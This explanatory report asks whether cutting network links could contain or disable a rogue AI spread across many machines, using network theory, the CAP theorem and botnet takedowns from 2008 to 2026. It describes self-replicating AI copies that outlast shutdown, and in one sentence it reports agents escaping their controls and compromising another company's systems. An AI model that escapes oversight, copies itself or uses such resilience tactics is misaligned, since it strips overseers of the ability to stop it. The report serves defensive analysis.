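# Whether Cutting Network Connections Could Disable an AI Spread Across Many Machines

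## What it means to cut a network and to disable an AI

People who hear that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could become dangerous often reply that someone could just unplug them. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office where officials raised the same idea. President Trump was more confident in September 2026, saying that people would "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

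Pulling the plug works for a program on one computer. But large AI services run on many computers in several data centres, and an AI that had copied itself could be on machines with different owners in different countries. *Un-unpluggability* points out that anyone who wants to stop such a system has to find every machine that keeps it running and then act against each one. The task is easier if all the machines depend on something they share, most obviously the network between them. Cutting that network might disable the AI without anyone having to find each machine.

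A distributed AI system is one whose training, running or copies are spread over many machines at different sites. A partition cuts a network into parts that cannot exchange data. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, defines a rogue AI as a system that acts outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" more strictly, also requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the stricter definition but concedes that the field has not agreed on one. Vermeer's definition suits the question of partition better, because whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible depends partly on whether a partition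 would work.

### How the internet joins separate networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks whose owners, among them telecom companies, cloud providers, universities and governments, pass traffic to one another. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 of them in January 2026 among those using the older form of internet address. Only some 11,400 carried traffic on behalf of other networks, and the rest sat at the edge. (A one-day count in The ISP Column (2025), Huston's regular series, gave 83,739. Vermeer's figure of about 200,000 is more than double either, and Huston's numbers, which come straight from routing data, are the safer ones.)

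Routing, the work of finding a path from one network to another, runs on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). APNIC's *BGP in review for 2025* (2026) describes BGP as the mechanism by which network operators announce their own addresses and learn everyone else's. Each network's router sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the list with the paths it has stored, keeps the best path to each address and passes that on. When a path disappears, the router switches to the best stored alternative. It announces that it can no longer reach the destination only if it has no alternative. A broken link therefore usually produces a detour, and a partition occurs only where no other path remains. The same review stresses that each network's routing table differs a little from the next and that none is authoritative.

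The domain name system sits on top of routing and works like a directory, turning names that people can remember into the numeric addresses that machines use, but it doesn't carry the traffic itself. The physical connections lie beneath routing. Submarine cables extend more than 1.7 million kilometres and carry over 99 per cent of international data traffic, according to Lamanauskas and Veverka in *The world is coming together to strengthen submarine cable resilience*. They suffer around 200 faults a year, most of them from fishing and anchors, but few users notice, because traffic takes another cable. Where there is no other cable, a fault can isolate a country, as it did Tonga for a week in 2024. An international advisory body warned that many countries still depend on a small number of cable systems, in a report announced in July 2026 by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.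 On land, networks often meet at exchange points, where they hand traffic directly to one another, which the Internet Society calls peering in its *IXP Tracker*. The Internet Society (2025) found 1,102 exchange points in one database in September 2025, and many networks also have private links.

### What a botnet is

Most of defenders' experience of fighting hostile software on many machines at once comes from botnets. A botnet is a set of infected computers, called bots, that obey a remote operator. The bots may be laptops, home routers or security cameras, and their owners often notice nothing while criminals use them to send spam, commit fraud or flood websites with traffic. The operator sends orders to the bots through a command channel. In the simplest design, the bots report to a few central servers. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2026), described such a botnet, in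 which 200 servers controlled at least 17 million devices. Other botnets use a peer-to-peer network, whose members pass messages to one another without a central server, so defenders have no small group of machines to target. A botnet may also have a fallback channel, a second route for regaining contact when the main one fails. CSIRT-IE, Ireland's national team for computer security incidents, gives the example of VPNFilter, malicious software whose first stage had several separate ways of finding its operator's current server. A takedown is an operation by authorities or companies to break a command channel. A resurgence occurs when the botnet comes back after a takedown or its operators return with a new botnet.

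### Partition and three measures that resemble it

In a partition, machines keep working and can still reach others on their side of the cut, but not those across it. This requires less than switching off the whole internet. In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, compared a full shutdown to closing all the roads in the world. A partition is like closing every road across one border. Traffic can continue on either side, but the closure fails if even one lane across the border stays open.

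Sinkholing leaves the network links in place but redirects some of the bots' traffic to machines that defenders control, so the operator loses contact with the bots. The EMOTET botnet had several hundred servers around the world. Police took over this infrastructure from the inside and redirected victims' infected machines to it, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*. The method can reach millions of machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security group, has sinkholed nearly 3 million devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet, according to CSIRT-IE. But sinkholing works only if the bots try to contact an address that defenders can take over.

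Seizing machines or switching them off takes the hardware out of use, whatever the state of the network. In the Dutch case, police seized several of the 200 servers, and the hosting company took the botnet offline. The effect on the 17 million devices resembled a partition, because they lost their route to the operator, but nobody had to cut a cable or visit anyone's home. When all the other machines depend on a few, acting on those few is much easier than isolating the rest.

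Revoking access applies to hosted services, where a company runs the AI on its own computers and can refuse the requests customers send over the internet. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, works on a similar principle. According to Axios, an operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even against an agent that tries to evade it, but that can be true only of resources that check those credentials. Even a developer's own service has more than one point of access. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a hypothetical engineer at OpenAI who discovers that GPT-4 has gone rogue. The engineer would have to turn off the chatbot and several separate services through which other companies' software used the same model, across multiple data centres.

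### Contain, degrade, eradicate

"Disabling" an AI can mean containing it (stopping its spread), degrading it (reducing what it can do), or eradicating it (removing it from every machine). Cutting network connections can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

In a hypothetical network of ten machines, five in half A and five in half B, every pair of machines has a direct link. That makes 45 links, with 10 inside each half and 25 between the halves. A rogue AI has placed complete copies of itself on three machines in half A. If defenders cut all 25 links between the halves, the AI can't reach half B, so they have contained it. They have not eradicated it, because three copies are still running in half A. Those copies may spread to the two clean machines there, and if the defenders restore the links, the AI can move into half B. To eradicate it, someone has to identify which machines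 in half A have copies and clean them.

Small changes to this example greatly alter the outcome. If the defenders miss one of the 25 links, the halves can still exchange data, and the cut may slow the spread without stopping it. If one machine in half B already held a copy, the AI could still spread on both sides after a perfect cut. If each of the ten machines held one tenth of a single model, with no complete copy anywhere, the same cut would stop the model from producing anything. This severe degradation would last only until the links were restored, because each machine would still hold its tenth.

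Gruetzemacher builds a response plan around the same distinction. Containment in this plan allows the AI to survive so long as it cannot operate freely, and a separate stage called threat neutralization has to follow before anyone lifts the restrictions. Lifting them too early puts the defenders back where they began. Vermeer similarly concludes that shutting down internet routing would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI, and adds that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet.

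### Four arrangements behind the word "distributed"

The effect of cutting a network depends on what the machines use it for, which varies widely among AI systems called "distributed."

One arrangement is decentralized training, in which developers train a single model on machines at several sites joined by ordinary internet links. Training adjusts the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the finished model. Each site works on its own share of the data, and the sites must combine their adjustments repeatedly throughout training. They need the network for these exchanges, but not continuously, since each site can do some work between exchanges.

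A trained model can also be split across machines, with each holding part of the weights. During inference, which means running the model to produce output, the machines must pass intermediate results from one to the next for every piece of output. This requires a fast network connection that stays up the whole time. If a machine drops out, inference stops unless the others can reach another machine that holds the same part of the weights.

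By contrast, an AI that exists as many complete copies can keep running when the network is cut. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a full working replica of itself (its weights, application code and software environment) on other machines without human supervision. Once such a copy is on adequate hardware, it needs the network only to spread further, coordinate with other copies and affect anything beyond its own machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a self-copying population of agents is loose in an open environment, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere it runs.

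The last arrangement looks the most widely spread but may depend on the network most. Many agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out a series of steps, run on machines all over the world, but one provider hosts the model. Each agent sends the provider a request whenever it needs a decision, so an agent that loses its connection to the provider cannot get its next one. The provider can usually cut agents off from the model by revoking their access, which would disrupt everyone else far less than partitioning the network by cutting links.

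Real systems can mix these arrangements. For example, a complete copy of a large model may be spread across several machines in one building. That copy would stay whole if the connections between cities were cut, but not if the connections inside the building were.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No one has tried a network partition on a rogue AI, and the incidents so far have called for other measures. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI overhauled its monitoring and began working towards automatic shutdown procedures. Both measures are for agents that a company runs itself. Gruetzemacher describes the study of how to respond to a loss of control as nascent, with the most relevant work appearing only within the past year.

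The available evidence comes from related subjects, and each kind leaves something out. Network theory can predict how many links must fail before a network breaks apart, but not what an AI would do in the fragments. Botnet takedowns, and the studies that measured their effects, are the closest existing case because they involve hostile software on real machines whose owners had not agreed to host it. But a bot cut off from its operator stops receiving orders, and a complete copy of an AI might not need any. Experiments in training and running models over the internet measure how heavily AI work depends on its connections, but the participants cooperate and nobody tries to cut them off. Government shutdowns and accidental outages show how complete a real cut gets and how it harms the people who lose access. Only policy analyses and crisis exercises address a rogue AI directly, and they have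 to assume most of what the other kinds of evidence try to measure.

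## What network theory predicts about cutting links

Network theorists model a network as nodes and links, then calculate how many they can remove before the rest breaks into small, disconnected pieces. A node can stand for a router, an infected computer in a peer-to-peer botnet or one of the independent networks that make up the internet. The calculation doesn't include what the nodes do, so its results apply to an AI only to the extent that the connections between the AI's machines resemble the model.

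The main measure is the giant component, the largest set of machines that can still reach one another, directly or through others, provided that set holds a sizeable share of the network. As machines disappear at random, the giant component shrinks, but it survives until the losses reach a threshold, beyond which only small fragments remain. *Network Science*, a textbook by the physicist Albert-László Barabási, describes this as a phase transition, a term for an abrupt change of state such as freezing.

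### The threshold for random removal

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the threshold from a simple condition. The giant component holds together only if the nodes reached by following a link within it have at least two links on average, counting the link just followed. If a node has no other link, the path ends there.

That average is higher than the plain average over all nodes, because a node with many links offers many ways to arrive at it. It equals K, the mean squared number of links per node divided by the mean number. A giant component exists as long as K is greater than 2. Removing a fraction f of the nodes at random lowers K to K(1 − f) + f. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for f gives the threshold:

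f = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

The formula assumes that nodes can have different numbers of links but otherwise connect at random. It is still a standard tool. The tutorial *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (2026), for example, recommends calculating K before running any simulation.

In a random network, the simplest case, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. K is then the mean number of links plus one, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(mean links). *Network resilience* (2020), a review, gives the threshold in this form. In a network of 10,000 machines with an average of 4 links each, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. When 5,000 machines have been removed, the other 5,000 have two links each on average, and about 4,000 of them can still reach one another. When 7,000 have been removed, the largest group contains only about 940 of the remaining 3,000. At 7,500, the remaining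 machines average one link each, and the giant component disappears. With an average of 10 links per machine, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

A partition removes links rather than machines, but the threshold for random cuts is the same, according to *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) and the review *Evolution of networks* (2001). In the network with 4 links per machine, someone cutting at random would have to sever 15,000 of the 20,000 links. Below the threshold, cutting links does less damage than removing the same share of machines, because every machine is still there. After a random cut of half the links, about 8,000 of the 10,000 machines could still reach one another.

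Defenders who know which links to cut can split a network with far fewer cuts. In the earlier example of ten machines, cutting the 25 links between the halves separated them completely. Cutting 25 of the 45 links at random would usually leave all ten machines connected. But the targeted cuts leave each half intact, whereas random cuts past the threshold break the whole network into small pieces. The threshold therefore measures only how hard it is to break up a whole network without knowing where to cut.

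The formula is also less reliable for small networks. It comes from percolation theory, a branch of mathematics that is typically exact only as the number of nodes grows without limit, as Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness of 'small' networks*. They derived separate predictions for small random networks. An AI with copies on a few dozen machines would be a small network, and chance would strongly affect how it broke apart.

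### Networks with hubs

In many real networks, links are distributed much less evenly than in a random network. Most nodes have one or two links, while a few hubs have hundreds. Theorists call a network scale-free if the number of nodes with k links is proportional to a fixed negative power of k, which allows some very large hubs.

Hubs raise the threshold for random removal because K depends on the square of each machine's number of links, which gives hubs great weight. Suppose 99,000 machines have 2 links each and 1,000 hubs have 202 each, with the links otherwise placed at random. The average is still 4 links, but K is 103 instead of 5, and the threshold rises from 75 per cent to 99 per cent. Random losses fall mostly on ordinary machines, which do little to hold the network together. Removing only the 1,000 hubs, 1 per cent of the machines, eliminates the giant component. Hubs have slightly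 more than half of all link ends, so the ordinary machines keep about one link each, and K falls to about 1.5.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found this contrast in simulations and then tested it on a map of the internet. The map had 6,209 nodes, each an independent network such as a telecom company's, joined by 12,200 links. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. Removing the same share starting with the most connected more than tripled it. The map broke apart when about 3 per cent of its nodes, fewer than 200 networks, were removed in this order.

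Estimates of how many random losses the internet can tolerate depend on the model. Cohen and colleagues assumed a scale-free network with more than a million nodes, for which K is about 100 or more, and concluded that over 99 per cent of the nodes would have to be lost before the network broke apart. *Network robustness and fragility* (2000) assumed smaller maximum hub sizes and put the figure at more than 80 per cent. Barabási's *Network Science* applies the formula to a map of 192,244 routers, the devices that forward traffic, and gets 97 per cent, although a table in the same chapter gives 92 per cent for random losses and 16 per cent for the removal of hubs. The difference between random and deliberate removal is therefore much better established than any single figure.

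A surviving giant component can also be a poor guide to how well a network still works. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues (2005) studied networks in which many nodes have only one link, as the internet reportedly did. After they deleted half the nodes, only about 25 per cent of the survivors remained in the giant component, compared with about 80 per cent in the random network with 4 links per machine. No giant component survived the loss of more than 90 per cent of the nodes. These networks are robust if judged by the threshold at which the giant component disappears, but most of their surviving machines are cut off from it well before that point.

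Cutting links may also slow communication between the machines that stay connected. In a well-connected network, the average number of steps between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so even huge networks have short paths. Cohen and colleagues argue that close to the breaking point it grows much faster, with the square root of the size of the giant component. They conclude that communication becomes very inefficient before the network breaks. If an AI's model is split across machines, each extra step would delay every piece of output, so cutting links could degrade the AI even without partitioning the network. Complete copies that rarely contact one another would be barely affected.

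All these results for hub removal assume an accurate map of the network. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* (2006) found that overlooking the biggest hub made removing the others drastically less effective. This seriously limits the theory's use against a rogue AI, since defenders might not know which machines it was running on, let alone how they were linked.

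### Whether the internet has such hubs

*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) argues that removing a few hubs would not break up the internet. A router can handle only so much traffic per second, and its owner can divide that capacity among many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators combine traffic from many users before sending it across a country. Routers in the core therefore have a few very fast links. The routers with many links sit at the edge, where they collect traffic from users, and losing one disconnects only the users nearby.

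Doyle and colleagues confirmed this pattern on Abilene, an American academic network that published exact details of its equipment. Its backbone joined routers in 11 cities in a sparse mesh with no hubs. They then compared two small model networks with identical lists of how many links each node had. One placed its most connected nodes at the centre, as in the scale-free model, and the other placed them at the edge, as in Abilene. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic. The researchers then deleted the routers whose loss did the most damage, one at a time, up to about a fifth of the total, rerouting traffic after each deletion. The network with central hubs was fragile. The Abilene-like network kept working well, and even after substantial damage it outperformed the other network intact.

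K depends only on how many links each node has, so it is the same for both networks, although they respond in opposite ways to losing their most connected nodes. The formula does not account for how the links are arranged, which also matters. The prediction of fragility still holds for a scale-free network with central hubs. But Doyle and colleagues concluded that the internet's network of physical routers would not split into separate parts "unless massive losses occurred", partly because it has several backbones that can take over from one another.

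The objection only partly undermines the 3 per cent figure, because Albert and colleagues mapped independent networks, while Doyle and colleagues were writing about routers. Independent networks do have hubs. *The Landscape of Fairness* (2025) examined a map from August 2025 and found that its sensitivity to changes in traffic closely resembled that of a standard hub model. But a node on such a map may be a company with equipment in hundreds of cities, and removing it means disabling all of that equipment at once. The 3 per cent is therefore a share of organisations, and a poor guide to how many cables or routers would have to fail. The figure is also old. The densest part of the 2025 map alone had 9,068 networks and more than 420,000 links, over 30 times as many links as the whole map used in 2000.

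Physical links also fail in groups, for instance when several cables share a trench, but the formula treats each loss as independent. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) accounted for such shared failures and found that exchange points were central to keeping the country's internet connected. A national network can therefore depend heavily on certain exchange points even if none of its routers is a hub of the scale-free kind.

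Doyle and colleagues did find the internet fragile in another respect. Its protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data, cope well with missing parts, because other parts route around them, but badly with parts that stay connected and misbehave, such as computers infected with worms. Neither finding helps defenders who want to stop a rogue AI by cutting links, since the internet is good at working around cuts and readily carries hostile software between machines that remain connected.

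### What machines can still do during a partition

Even a complete partition need not stop the machines on either side. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved that machines sharing data that users can read and change cannot guarantee both consistency and availability when a partition is possible. The system is consistent if every answer reflects the latest completed change, as though a single machine handled all requests in turn. It is available if every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer. Computer scientists call this result the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

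The proof starts with two groups of machines that lose every message sent between them. A user changes the data in one group, and later another user asks for it in the other. Since no message has arrived, the second group is in the same position as if the change had never happened. If it answers, it gives the old value and breaks consistency, and if it waits for a message from the first group, the user gets no answer for as long as the cut lasts. Adding clocks does not remove this dilemma, but it lets a machine conclude after a set time that a message is lost, so that it gives out old data only when there is a real fault.

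For example, a theatre has box offices in Lisbon and Montreal, each with a computer that holds a copy of the seating plan. One seat is left when the connection between the offices fails.

| Task | During the cut | When the link returns |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the price of a ticket by the number of people in a group | Continues normally | Nothing to repair |
| Show which seats are free | Continues, but may be out of date | The computers exchange their changes |
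| Sell the last seat, with a rule against double booking | Halts until the offices can confirm the sale with each other | Sales resume |
| Sell the last seat without waiting for confirmation | Continues, but both offices may sell it | The computers discover the double sale, and the theatre has to refund a customer |

Designers of real services make different choices. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) gives the example of Chubby, a Google service that helps other programs coordinate. Chubby puts consistency first and would become unavailable if its servers were partitioned. Web caches, which store copies of pages close to readers, keep delivering pages during a partition, though the pages may be out of date. Many large systems mix the two approaches, so a partition stops some of their functions and leaves others running.

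Once the links are restored, the machines can update outdated data automatically. In one method that Gilbert and Lynch describe in the 2002 paper, a central machine numbers each new value and keeps sending it until every other machine has confirmed receipt. Every machine catches up once messages have flowed without loss for long enough. But exchanging data cannot undo actions that the machines took in the outside world during the cut, such as selling a customer the worthless ticket.

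The theorem does not apply to tasks that need no coordination. Gilbert and Lynch's example is a service that returns π to 100 decimal places, which any server can do alone. A complete copy of a trained AI model can answer a question in much the same way, because its weights no longer change and it doesn't need to consult other copies. Copies that draw on one bank account or divide a job are more like the box offices, because they must either wait or risk spending the same money twice. A model split across both sides of the cut has neither option and stops working.

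### Repair, adaptation and useful fragments

The theory of thresholds describes a static network. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2001), an influential review, acknowledges that robustness almost always involves change over time, but covers only the pattern of links. The formula treats every removed link as permanently lost. But operators repair cables and reconnect customers, often within hours or days, and a network that regains links as quickly as it loses them may never reach the threshold.

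The formula also does not allow surviving machines to form new links. Doyle and colleagues stress that connections between programs are far less constrained than cables. Two programs that have never exchanged data may be able to start doing so as long as some physical route joins their machines. A prediction based on which machines communicate today could therefore underestimate how well they would stay connected after a cut. It could also overestimate this by ignoring overload. When part of a network fails, its traffic moves elsewhere, and *Network Science* describes how this can cause further failures far from the original one. Nobody can tell which error would be larger without knowing how a particular system would respond.

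For an AI, the theory's most important omission is whether a fragment of the network is useful by itself. The giant component measures how many machines can reach one another, but an AI may need all of them or only one. Suppose someone cuts links at random in the same network of 10,000 machines and 20,000 links. If the AI's model needed 5,000 machines in contact with one another, it would stop once about 65 per cent of the links had gone, before the 75 per cent threshold at which the giant component disappears. If every machine held a complete copy, all 10,000 copies could still run after every link had been cut.

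## Botnet takedowns from 2008 to 2026: which held and which failed

Botnet operators repair their networks, which the threshold formulas don't account for. After a cut, they move to new servers or infect new machines, sometimes within hours. Companies and police forces have attacked botnets' command channels many times since 2008, and the results show how long a cut lasts when someone is working to undo it.

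### McColo and Conficker

The takedown closest to a pure disconnection was that of McColo, a web-hosting company in California. In 2008 it hosted the command servers of several of the world's largest spam botnets, including Srizbi, which had several hundred thousand bots. The reporter Brian Krebs showed evidence of this to the companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on 11 November two of them cut it off. Nobody touched the bots or arrested their operators. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost at once.

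The operators then looked for new hosts. McColo briefly regained a connection through another provider that weekend, long enough for at least one operator to direct bots to new servers. As a fallback, Srizbi bots that lost their servers tried a series of new domain names. Security researchers registered those names for about two weeks, until it became too expensive. Srizbi's operators then registered the next ones and recovered their botnet. By the spring of 2009, spam had returned to roughly its earlier level.

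Conficker had a fallback of this kind on a much larger scale. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it infected several million Windows machines from late 2008. Each machine calculated a daily list of domain names where the worm's creators might leave instructions. The creators needed to register only one name on the list, so defenders had to deny them every name. Microsoft, the organisations that manage domain names and several security companies formed a coalition to register or block the names in advance. In 2009 the creators released a version that generated 50,000 names a day, and the coalition set out to register or block those too.

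Blocking domain names did not fully cut off Conficker, because infected machines could also pass files directly to one another, and in April 2009 some of them received an update that way. But its creators never used the whole network for a major attack. The coalition denied them control without cleaning the machines, many of which stayed infected for years, so it had to keep blocking new domain names every day.

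Other defenders adopted the method. In 2016, police and security specialists arrested five suspects and sinkholed more than 800,000 domains belonging to Avalanche, a network that criminals used to run many kinds of malware, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybercrime network Avalanche brought down by global operation*. The Shadowserver Foundation was still sinkholing more than 20 kinds of Avalanche malware in May 2019. When Microsoft and the security company Bitsight disrupted the Necurs spam botnet in March 2020, they had to deal with millions of domain names its bots might try to contact.

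### Kelihos and Gameover Zeus

A peer-to-peer botnet has no host like McColo to disconnect, so defenders learned to take over such networks from within. In September 2011 Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky redirected about 40,000 bots in Kelihos, a spam botnet, to a machine they controlled. A new version soon appeared. In March 2012 Kaspersky, the American security company CrowdStrike and others isolated more than 100,000 machines running that version, but within days the operator had another one in use. Both times the technique worked on the machines it reached, but it could not prevent the operator from infecting others.

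Kelihos ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, and American authorities took over the network. Levashov later pleaded guilty in the United States. The arrest was probably decisive, since earlier takeovers without one had failed, but it happened alongside the 2017 takeover, so nobody can fully separate their effects.

Gameover Zeus, which stole banking details, was larger. American authorities estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. Its bots communicated peer to peer and could fall back on a changing list of domain names if that failed. Blocking either channel alone would have left the other available, so in June 2014 authorities and companies from several countries blocked both together. American prosecutors charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, who remained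 free in Russia. A modified version appeared that July but never approached the size of the original. The takedown held without an arrest, which one would not have expected from Kelihos alone.

Some takedowns stop the original malware but not its makers. The Shadowserver Foundation says that in May 2018 American authorities and companies sinkholed VPNFilter, router malware that had several ways of finding its operator's server. In February 2022, British and American agencies announced that they had found Cyclops Blink, which they considered a more advanced replacement for VPNFilter. By contrast, when German police and Shadowserver sinkholed a botnet that had disrupted internet service for about a million German customers, police also caught the man behind it, and prosecutors in Germany and Britain brought cases against him.

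### Emotet, Glupteba and Qakbot

In 2021, police began removing malware from victims' computers as well as seizing large botnets. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers, and its operators sold other criminals access to them. In January 2021, police from several countries took control of its servers in what Gizmodo's *‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’ Botnet Disrupted by Global Police Sting* calls Operation Ladybird. According to Eurojust, national computer emergency teams received information about victims so that they could notify them and begin the clean-up. In April, the police used the captured servers to send the infected computers a file that removed Emotet.

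The Emotet takedown was about as thorough as a takedown gets, yet Emotet was back in November 2021. Ukrainian police had identified two people who helped run its servers, but the leaders remained free. The new version spread at first through computers already infected by another botnet, TrickBot, so the leaders did not need their old bots. The clean-up only delayed them by about ten months.

In December 2021 Google disrupted Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, and sued two Russians it accused of running it. Google warned then that the operators would probably try to regain control, because Glupteba's fallback channel relied on the public record of Bitcoin transactions, which no company or court can switch off. Glupteba was active again by June 2022.

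The FBI's operation against Qakbot in August 2023 followed much the same plan as the one against Emotet. Agents gained access to the botnet's infrastructure, redirected its traffic to FBI-controlled servers and used those servers to send the infected computers an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reported more than 700,000 infected computers and the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but no arrests. The Shadowserver Foundation explains that the count of infected computers comes from the criminals' own database of infections between July 2019 and August 2023, so many of the computers may no longer have been infected by the day of the takedown. The uninstaller also didn't remove any other malware that Qakbot had installed.

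Microsoft detected a small campaign of new Qakbot emails that December. In May 2025, the Justice Department indicted Qakbot's alleged leader, MeriTalk reported. Prosecutors alleged that the group had kept attacking companies by other means after losing the botnet. Emotet returned under its own name, whereas the people behind Qakbot seem mostly to have changed tools. A count of returning botnets would leave out much of this second kind of recovery.

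### Danabot and Lumma

The Qakbot indictment was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that cybercriminals depend on. The operation also targeted DanaBot, malware that had infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*. The department charged 16 people, including two from Novosibirsk, Russia, and its partners disrupted the botnet.

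Danabot returned six months after it was disrupted in May 2025. Paganini (2025), in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*, reports that researchers at the security company Zscaler found a new version in November with new command servers. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, also recorded the return. Criminal charges do little to stop people from working while they live in a country that will not extradite them, although the charges may make travel and business harder.

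Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered even faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Microsoft had found Lumma on about 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. The operators began rebuilding within weeks, and by July researchers at the security company Trend Micro judged that activity was close to its earlier level. The operation took domains, which are cheap to replace, and left Lumma's developer free.

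### Repeated cuts against Aisuru and Kimwolf

Some defenders cut connections repeatedly instead of relying on one large operation. The American network company Lumen tried this against the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked devices that served Chinese state-backed hackers. After Lumen published its findings, one part of the botnet fell silent for about fifteen days. Lumen's *KV-botnet* concludes that the operators were busy restoring more important parts. The company watched them set up replacement servers and, in early January 2024, blocked traffic to those too.

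Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf were a harder test. Both took over household devices such as routers, cameras and television boxes. Aisuru's operators used them mainly to flood targets with traffic, while Kimwolf mainly relayed internet traffic for others but also launched very large floods. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that Aisuru went quiet in September 2024 after researchers exposed it, then reappeared in new versions in October and November.

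In August 2025 authorities seized Rapper Bot, a rival of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, and arrested its alleged leader. Chris Formosa, a security engineer at Lumen, said in CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* that the takedown helped Aisuru and Kimwolf reach full strength. Botnets of this type compete for the same poorly protected devices, so when a takedown removes one operator but leaves the devices vulnerable, another operator can take them over.

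From October 2025, Lumen discarded traffic to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets' command servers as fast as it could find them. This is the closest case to a partition since McColo, because Lumen left the servers and bots running and blocked only the traffic between them. It blocked more than 550 servers in four months, but Paganini (2026), in *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, reports that the operators restored Kimwolf within hours of the early blocks. Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October and more than 2 million by January. Lumen could block only traffic that crossed its own network, and the operators kept obtaining new servers. The blocking may have slowed Kimwolf's growth, but it did not contain the botnet.

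Fixing the weakness through which Kimwolf spread slowed the botnet somewhat after the security company Synthient made the weakness public on 2 January 2026, according to the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). But several new botnets then copied Kimwolf's way of spreading.

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf and two competitors, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure of domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, and Canadian and German action against the suspected operators.

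Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) describes the aftermath using Aisuru commands the company had been recording since February. The operators issued an average of 1,559 attack commands a day in the three weeks before the operation, and none on the day of the seizure. Bitsight saw nothing more for three weeks, then found a new version of the malware in mid-April. After that, the operators averaged 521 commands a day, a third of the earlier rate, with repeated interruptions lasting several days.

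Bitsight may have missed some activity by the operators during the three-week silence, because it lost its own connection to the botnet then and regained it only through the new version. The lasting fall to a third is firmer evidence, since Bitsight had reconnected by the time it measured the fall.

Aisuru's operators tried hard to limit the damage from the seizure. In the week beginning 24 March, Bitsight counted 133 active command addresses, 123 of them new. The authorities had not closed every route at once, and the domain that bots used to find their servers worked until about 27 March, eight days after the seizure. But the operators' effort failed, and for months afterwards Aisuru typically relied on about one address a week. The takedown left it smaller and more centralised. By early July Bitsight had stopped seeing attack commands, although the operators were still using Aisuru's bots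 to look for more devices to infect. They had also begun to use a decentralised directory to locate servers for a new program, which Bitsight interprets as an attempt to withstand future domain seizures.

Kimwolf remained active after police arrested a suspected operator. Canadian police had searched an Ottawa address on the day of the March operation. American prosecutors filed charges on 10 April, according to Alaska Native News (2026). KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that police arrested a 23-year-old man on 20 May on suspicion of building and running the botnet. The charges remain allegations. Bitsight recorded Kimwolf searching for new devices from at least 5 June and distributing malicious software on 7 July. KrebsOnSecurity's sources had named a second prime suspect, in Germany, and Bitsight found that Kimwolf and Aisuru shared infrastructure. If several people can run a botnet, arresting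 one of them may not stop it.

Plenty of devices are available for building another botnet. On 2 November 2026, Google and its partners announced that they had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes that came with malware preinstalled. According to KrebsOnSecurity, people involved expected the action to also cut the botnet's access to over 10 million other compromised systems.

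### Sality

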